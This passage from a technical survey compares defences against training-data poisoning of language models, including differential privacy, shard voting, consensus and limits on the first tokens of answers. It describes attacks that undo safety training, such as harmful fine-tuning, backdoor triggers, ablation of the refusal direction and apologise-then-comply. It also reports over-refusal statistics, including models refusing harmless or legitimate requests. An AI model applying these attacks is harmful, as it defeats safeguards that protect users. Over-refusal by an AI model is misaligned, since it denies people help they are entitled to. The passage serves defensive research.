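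- *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) found that the loss gap shrank with size, from under 1% for a smaller model to under 0.6% for a larger one that uses 8 billion parameters per token. The larger model's scores on other tasks were comparable to those of its 16-bit version.
- *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compared several 4-bit methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. After 160 billion tokens, the training loss was 0.87% to 2.88% higher than with BF16, which corresponds to a perplexity about 2% to 7% higher.

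Scaling laws help explain the loss in capability. According to Agrusa and colleagues, the paper that introduced the Quartet method found that rounding errors in the model's predictions make it use its parameters less efficiently, while systematic errors in the rounded gradients make it use its data less efficiently. The best 4-bit methods therefore try to make the rounding of gradients correct on average.

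Results from 4-bit training are a poor guide to how much accuracy a model would lose if rounding were used as a defence. The methods that Agrusa and colleagues compare still keep high-precision weights, so small influences from the data can add up. A procedure that discarded those influences would probably lose much more accuracy.

An average loss can also hide which predictions got worse. A model could forget many rare facts while its average loss rose by less than 1%, because those facts contribute little to the average.

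### The methods compared

The table lists the main methods and their drawbacks. The accuracy figures come from different tasks and models, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. But they suggest that protecting against changes in the training data lowers accuracy considerably, since 4-bit training, which had the smallest measured drop, does not guarantee this protection.

| Method | What it limits | What it guarantees | Accuracy lost | Training cost | Cost per answer |
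|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong regularization | How far one example moves the weights | A bound on the change in loss for any input, if the loss is convex | Worse fit to the training data; no figure for language models | About the same as usual | One model |
| Replicable learning | Differences between runs on fresh data | Probably the identical result, if the data come from the same source | Little if there is enough data; impossible for some tasks | Far more data: about 193,000 values instead of 1,060 to estimate one mean | One model |
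| DP-SGD | Each example's gradient | A bound on the probability of any outcome, useful for a few changed examples | TriviaQA: 11.2% against 39.8%, partly due to other differences; film reviews: up to 7.6 points | Very large batches, and a much smaller model for the same computation | One model |
| Vote over shards | The number of models each example reaches | The same answer after a stated number of changes | House numbers: 10.1 points, with added noise | One model per shard, with little extra data processing | Every model runs: 150 seconds for 500 models in turn, against 0.3 for one |
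| Consensus between sources | Behaviour that only some sources teach | None for the final model | Little in the test with medical advice, but it can remove useful behaviour that one source lacks | One model per source, new answers to every prompt and a final model | One model |
| 4-bit pretraining | The precision of calculations | None against changed data | Training loss about 0.6% to 3% higher; similar scores on other tasks | Lower than in 16 bits on suitable chips | One model, cheaper if it also runs in 4 bits |

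## Whether the limit can be confined to alignment-relevant decisions

DP-SGD and voting reduce a model's capability largely because they suppress rare facts along with rare poison. Developers could avoid most of that loss if they only had to limit the few decisions that matter most for safety. The hopeful argument for this has three premises:

1. Some alignment-relevant decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, carry little information.
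2. A model can learn these decisions from little data and make them with a wide margin.
3. Developers can limit how the training data affect these decisions without limiting the rest of the model.

If all three are true, developers can make refusals stable and lose little capability.

### How much information a refusal carries

The choice between refusing and complying is a single bit, but the rule for making it across every possible request can be very complicated. For example, a model should refuse to explain how to blow up a house but agree to explain how to blow up a balloon.

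Large models now handle the easy cases well. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave 7,664 test prompts to six commercial models. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words. They refused more of the harder harmless prompts, 6% to 33% in OR-Bench-Hard and 15% to 45% in FalseReject.

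Coarse rules do worst on specialist requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on biology prompts and found that they refused 20% of those written as legitimate research requests. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the legitimate prompts and 95.3% of the dual-use ones, which could serve good or bad ends. DeepSeek R1 refused 0.4% of the legitimate prompts and none of the dual-use ones. Refusing nearly all such prompts and refusing almost none are both simple rules that are presumably easy to keep stable, but neither separates the two kinds of request.

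Making finer distinctions takes a more capable model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that screen requests to a chatbot and its answers for dangerous content. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test and 26% of those in a much harder one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes.

One result suggests that part of the rule may still be simple. *TenetBench* (2026) gave 14 models 279 requests that conflict with professional codes of ethics, each paired with a harmless version. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 187 of the conflicting requests and seven of the harmless ones. The 11 models ranked below the top three made 274 refusals together, and Sonnet 5 also refused the same request in 251 of these cases (92%), compared with about two thirds expected by chance. The models thus seem to rank the requests in much the same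 order and differ mainly in where in that order they start refusing.

A cutoff on such a ranking takes only a few bits to store. But the ranking depends on everything the model has learned about chemistry, law or medicine, so an attacker could corrupt how the model ranks a request without changing the cutoff.

Some requests also need more than two possible responses. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that replaces "brittle, binary refusal boundaries" with a reward for being as helpful as safety allows, so a model can answer a dual-use question in general terms without the dangerous details. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) found that minor rewording can change how models respond to such questions. The first premise therefore holds for plainly dangerous and plainly harmless requests but fails for many in between.

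### Learning to refuse from few examples

A model can learn a coarse refusal rule from very little data. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which had no earlier safety training, on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals. The model then complied with 2% of plainly harmful requests but properly answered only about 40% of harmless requests that sounded similar.

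The refusals in this data began with a stock apology and then gave a reason. When Kim and Kim removed the apology and rewrote each reason to name the requested action, the model answered 80% and 72% of the harmless requests in their two tests. It complied with 4% to 5% of the harmful ones. The model therefore learned a much finer rule from more informative examples, without needing more of them.

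The training method matters too. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three methods on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, using a few thousand safety prompts. After training, the models refused between 0.8% and 62.4% of the harmless XSTest questions. The safest combination complied with none of the harmful requests in one test but refused 31.6% of the harmless questions.

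Refusal is easy to learn because the model mainly has to learn the first few words. Training on an example pushes up each token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 1% and then gives the next word of the apology 95%, their scores are pushed up in proportion to 0.99 and 0.05. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The proof assumes that a model without safety training can continue a refusal almost with certainty. Real models are less certain, but Lyu and colleagues measured a sharp rise in confidence after the first few tokens.

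*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* shows how much the opening words of an answer affect whether the rest is harmful. Without safety training, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of dangerous requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%.

Fine-tuning can change the first words back just as easily. The same researchers trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites work in which ten examples were enough to undo a model's safety training.

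The second premise therefore combines two different margins. Before the attack, the chat model almost always refused, so its margin was wide in terms of probability, but it was narrow in terms of the number of training examples needed to reverse the decision. These attacks used an entire fine-tuning set rather than a few examples among many, but ordinary training does not ensure that a confident refusal will withstand even a small change in the training data.

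### Limiting changes to the first few words

If the first words are so important, developers can limit how far fine-tuning moves them. The researchers who ran the 100-example attack also tested this remedy. They multiplied each token's gradient by

w = 2 / (1 + (p_now / p_before)^β),

where p_before is the token's probability in the original chat model and p_now is its current probability. The multiplier starts at 1 and falls as training makes the token more likely. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely, the multiplier is 0.48 for the first token, 0.02 for the next four and 0.89 later in the answer. Training can therefore change the content of an answer fairly freely but can hardly change its opening.

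The table shows how often Llama-2-7B's chat version gave harmful answers after each kind of fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary training | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Backdoor, requests with the trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% |

The last row is encouraging because the training data had nothing to do with dangerous requests. The limit also reduced performance only slightly. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 41.7% to 37.4%, and scores on the two other tasks fell by less than two points. In a second model, Gemma, the protection was similar and performance fell by almost nothing.

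This is the strongest empirical support for the hopeful argument, since it limits one kind of decision and leaves most learning intact. But it has no certificate. The multiplier never reaches zero, so enough poisoned examples could still change the opening. An attacker who knows about the limit could also teach the model to apologise first and then comply.

### Whether refusal is a separate part of the model

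*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) made refusal look easy to isolate. As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers subtracted the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones to get a single direction. Removing this direction largely stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) cites studies in which less than 1% of a model's parameters carry its safety behaviour.

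*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later found that refusal has a more complicated structure and can depend on up to five independent directions in every model tested.

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers could filter harmful learning out of a fine-tuned model. In five models, they identified the directions in which safety training had changed the weights most. They then fine-tuned the models on 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful answers, and removed the part of the resulting weight change along those directions. This reduced harmfulness and mathematical ability together, because any training, useful or harmful, has a large effect along those directions.

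These findings are compatible because a refusal may depend on a single direction in the activations that training on almost any subject can affect. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on insecure code changed how models answered unrelated questions. Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear separation, so a more complicated filter might still work. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) tries to create the missing separation by rewriting the weights so that safety and new tasks use different parts of them.

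Developers can avoid the problem by giving the decision to a separate classifier with its own weights and training data, as some already do. In Jordan's tests, a classifier blocked 794 prompts before Claude Opus 5 could finish answering, and the model itself refused another 790. But 517 of the blocked prompts came from sets labelled harmless. A separate classifier makes the third premise true for the decision to block, though it also blocks prompts that the model might have answered.

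### Designs compared

The table lists five ways to confine the limit. Each leaves some training data unprotected.

| Design | State of the evidence | Data left unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Private training on preference labels | Tested for answer quality; a proposal as a defence against poisoning | Prompts, answers, added pairs and all other training stages |
| Preference tuning on shards, with a vote | Tested with 20 models | All other training stages, including the data behind the shared starting model |
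| Limit on the first few words during fine-tuning | Tested against several attacks; no guarantee | Data behind the original chat model |
| Voted refuse-or-comply gate | Proposal | Data behind the voters' shared starting model and the model that writes the answers |
| Return to the starting model when sources disagree | Tested on medical advice; a proposal for refusals | Data behind the starting model, and harms that all sources teach |

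Preference labels are easy to protect because swapping one changes the gradient in a simple way. Let h be the difference between the DPO scores of answers A and B. If the annotator prefers A, the gradient of the loss is −σ(−h)·∇h, where ∇h is the gradient of h. If the annotator prefers B, it is σ(h)·∇h. Since σ(h) + σ(−h) = 1, the two differ by exactly ∇h, which depends on the text but not on the label.

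Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, therefore add randomness only along this direction, whereas DP-SGD adds noise to every weight. They randomly rescale each pair's loss, and they trained models with up to 32 billion parameters without a notable drop in quality. They designed the method to keep annotators' preferences private. As a defence, it would limit the effect of a few swapped labels, but its guarantee does not cover an attacker who can write new answers or add pairs. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) develops private versions of preference tuning that performed better than methods based on DP-SGD.

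Sharding the preference data also protects against added and altered pairs, but the certificate for an answer's first token covered at most nine changes with 20 models. The certificate could be much larger if many small classifiers, each trained on its own shard, voted only on whether to refuse, and a single large model wrote the answer when the vote allowed it. Olmo 3 Instruct's 110,295 safety prompts would fill 430 shards with 256 prompts each, the number that Kim and Kim used. If all 430 classifiers voted to refuse a request, the decision would stay the same after up to 214 examples were added or removed, which is close to the 250 documents that were enough for a backdoor in pretraining. But classifiers trained on so little data might also refuse most harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the large certificate would be available mainly for a coarse rule.

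Running 430 language models for every request would take a lot of computation, but the voters could be much simpler. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a linear classifier can recognise harmful content from a model's activations at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The large model could therefore compute these activations once, and hundreds of linear classifiers could vote on them with almost no extra computation. Levine and Feizi's image classifiers benefited greatly from shared features of this kind. However, the certificate would not cover the large model's training data.

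Another option is to make the model write out its decision. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write a short assessment of the request and then a decision, which controls the rest of the reply. Models trained on separate shards could vote on that decision instead of on the many possible openings of an answer, though this combination is also only a proposal.

A gate of this kind cannot stop the large model from giving bad medical advice in reply to an innocent question. It also cannot detect a backdoor that only changes the content of permitted answers, unless it checks the answers as well.

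The base-relative rule, which returns to the starting model when sources disagree, works only if the starting model already refuses harmful requests. Narang and colleagues ran their medical test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had safety training. The original Llama-2-7B would be a poor model to return to because it had no safety training.

A coarse gate could also fall back to a weaker model, which would make its false alarms less harmful. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Claude Fable 5, a less capable model answers it. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch. A voted gate could handle close votes the same way, so that a false alarm would lead to a worse answer instead of none.

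### Stability can preserve mistakes

A limit that makes it harder for poisoned data to remove correct refusals also makes mistaken refusals harder to correct. Such mistakes are common. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) tested 18 model configurations on requests for help in getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that allowed a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the time. They discussed the reasons against the rule in 57.5% of cases, but often still did not help.

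Nguyen and colleagues found a related conflict inside models. They looked for refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, safety gains that do not reduce capability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small edits. None of the three training methods they examined achieved all of these.

The usual reply is that a developer can retrain on many examples, whereas an attacker controls only a few. Differential privacy fits this reply well because its guarantee weakens so quickly as the number of changed examples grows that it hardly restricts a developer who adds 1,000 corrections.

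Voting is less favourable to the developer. Suppose all 430 voters wrongly refuse a harmless request, and one new example is enough to change a voter's mind. If a hash assigns the examples to shards, a developer needs about 300 differently worded corrections on average to win a majority. An attacker who knows the hash can choose wordings that each reach a different shard, and so needs only 216.

Developers' main advantage is that they control the training procedure. They can put a few trusted corrections into every shard, and the certificate still covers changes to the rest of the data because those corrections stay the same whatever the attacker does. They can also relax the limit on an answer's first words when they train on data they have checked. The protection then depends on keeping attackers out of the trusted set.

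Corrections can be quick when developers control the data. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because it judged misuse more dangerous than many false alarms. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with advice from experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. This cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic did not describe the classifier as private or voted, so the example supports separate classifiers more than stable learning.

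The reply is weaker when the attacker controls a whole data source, or when a new danger appears and developers have few genuine examples of it. Developers also have to notice a mistake before they can correct it, and they can't detect one from a unanimous vote.
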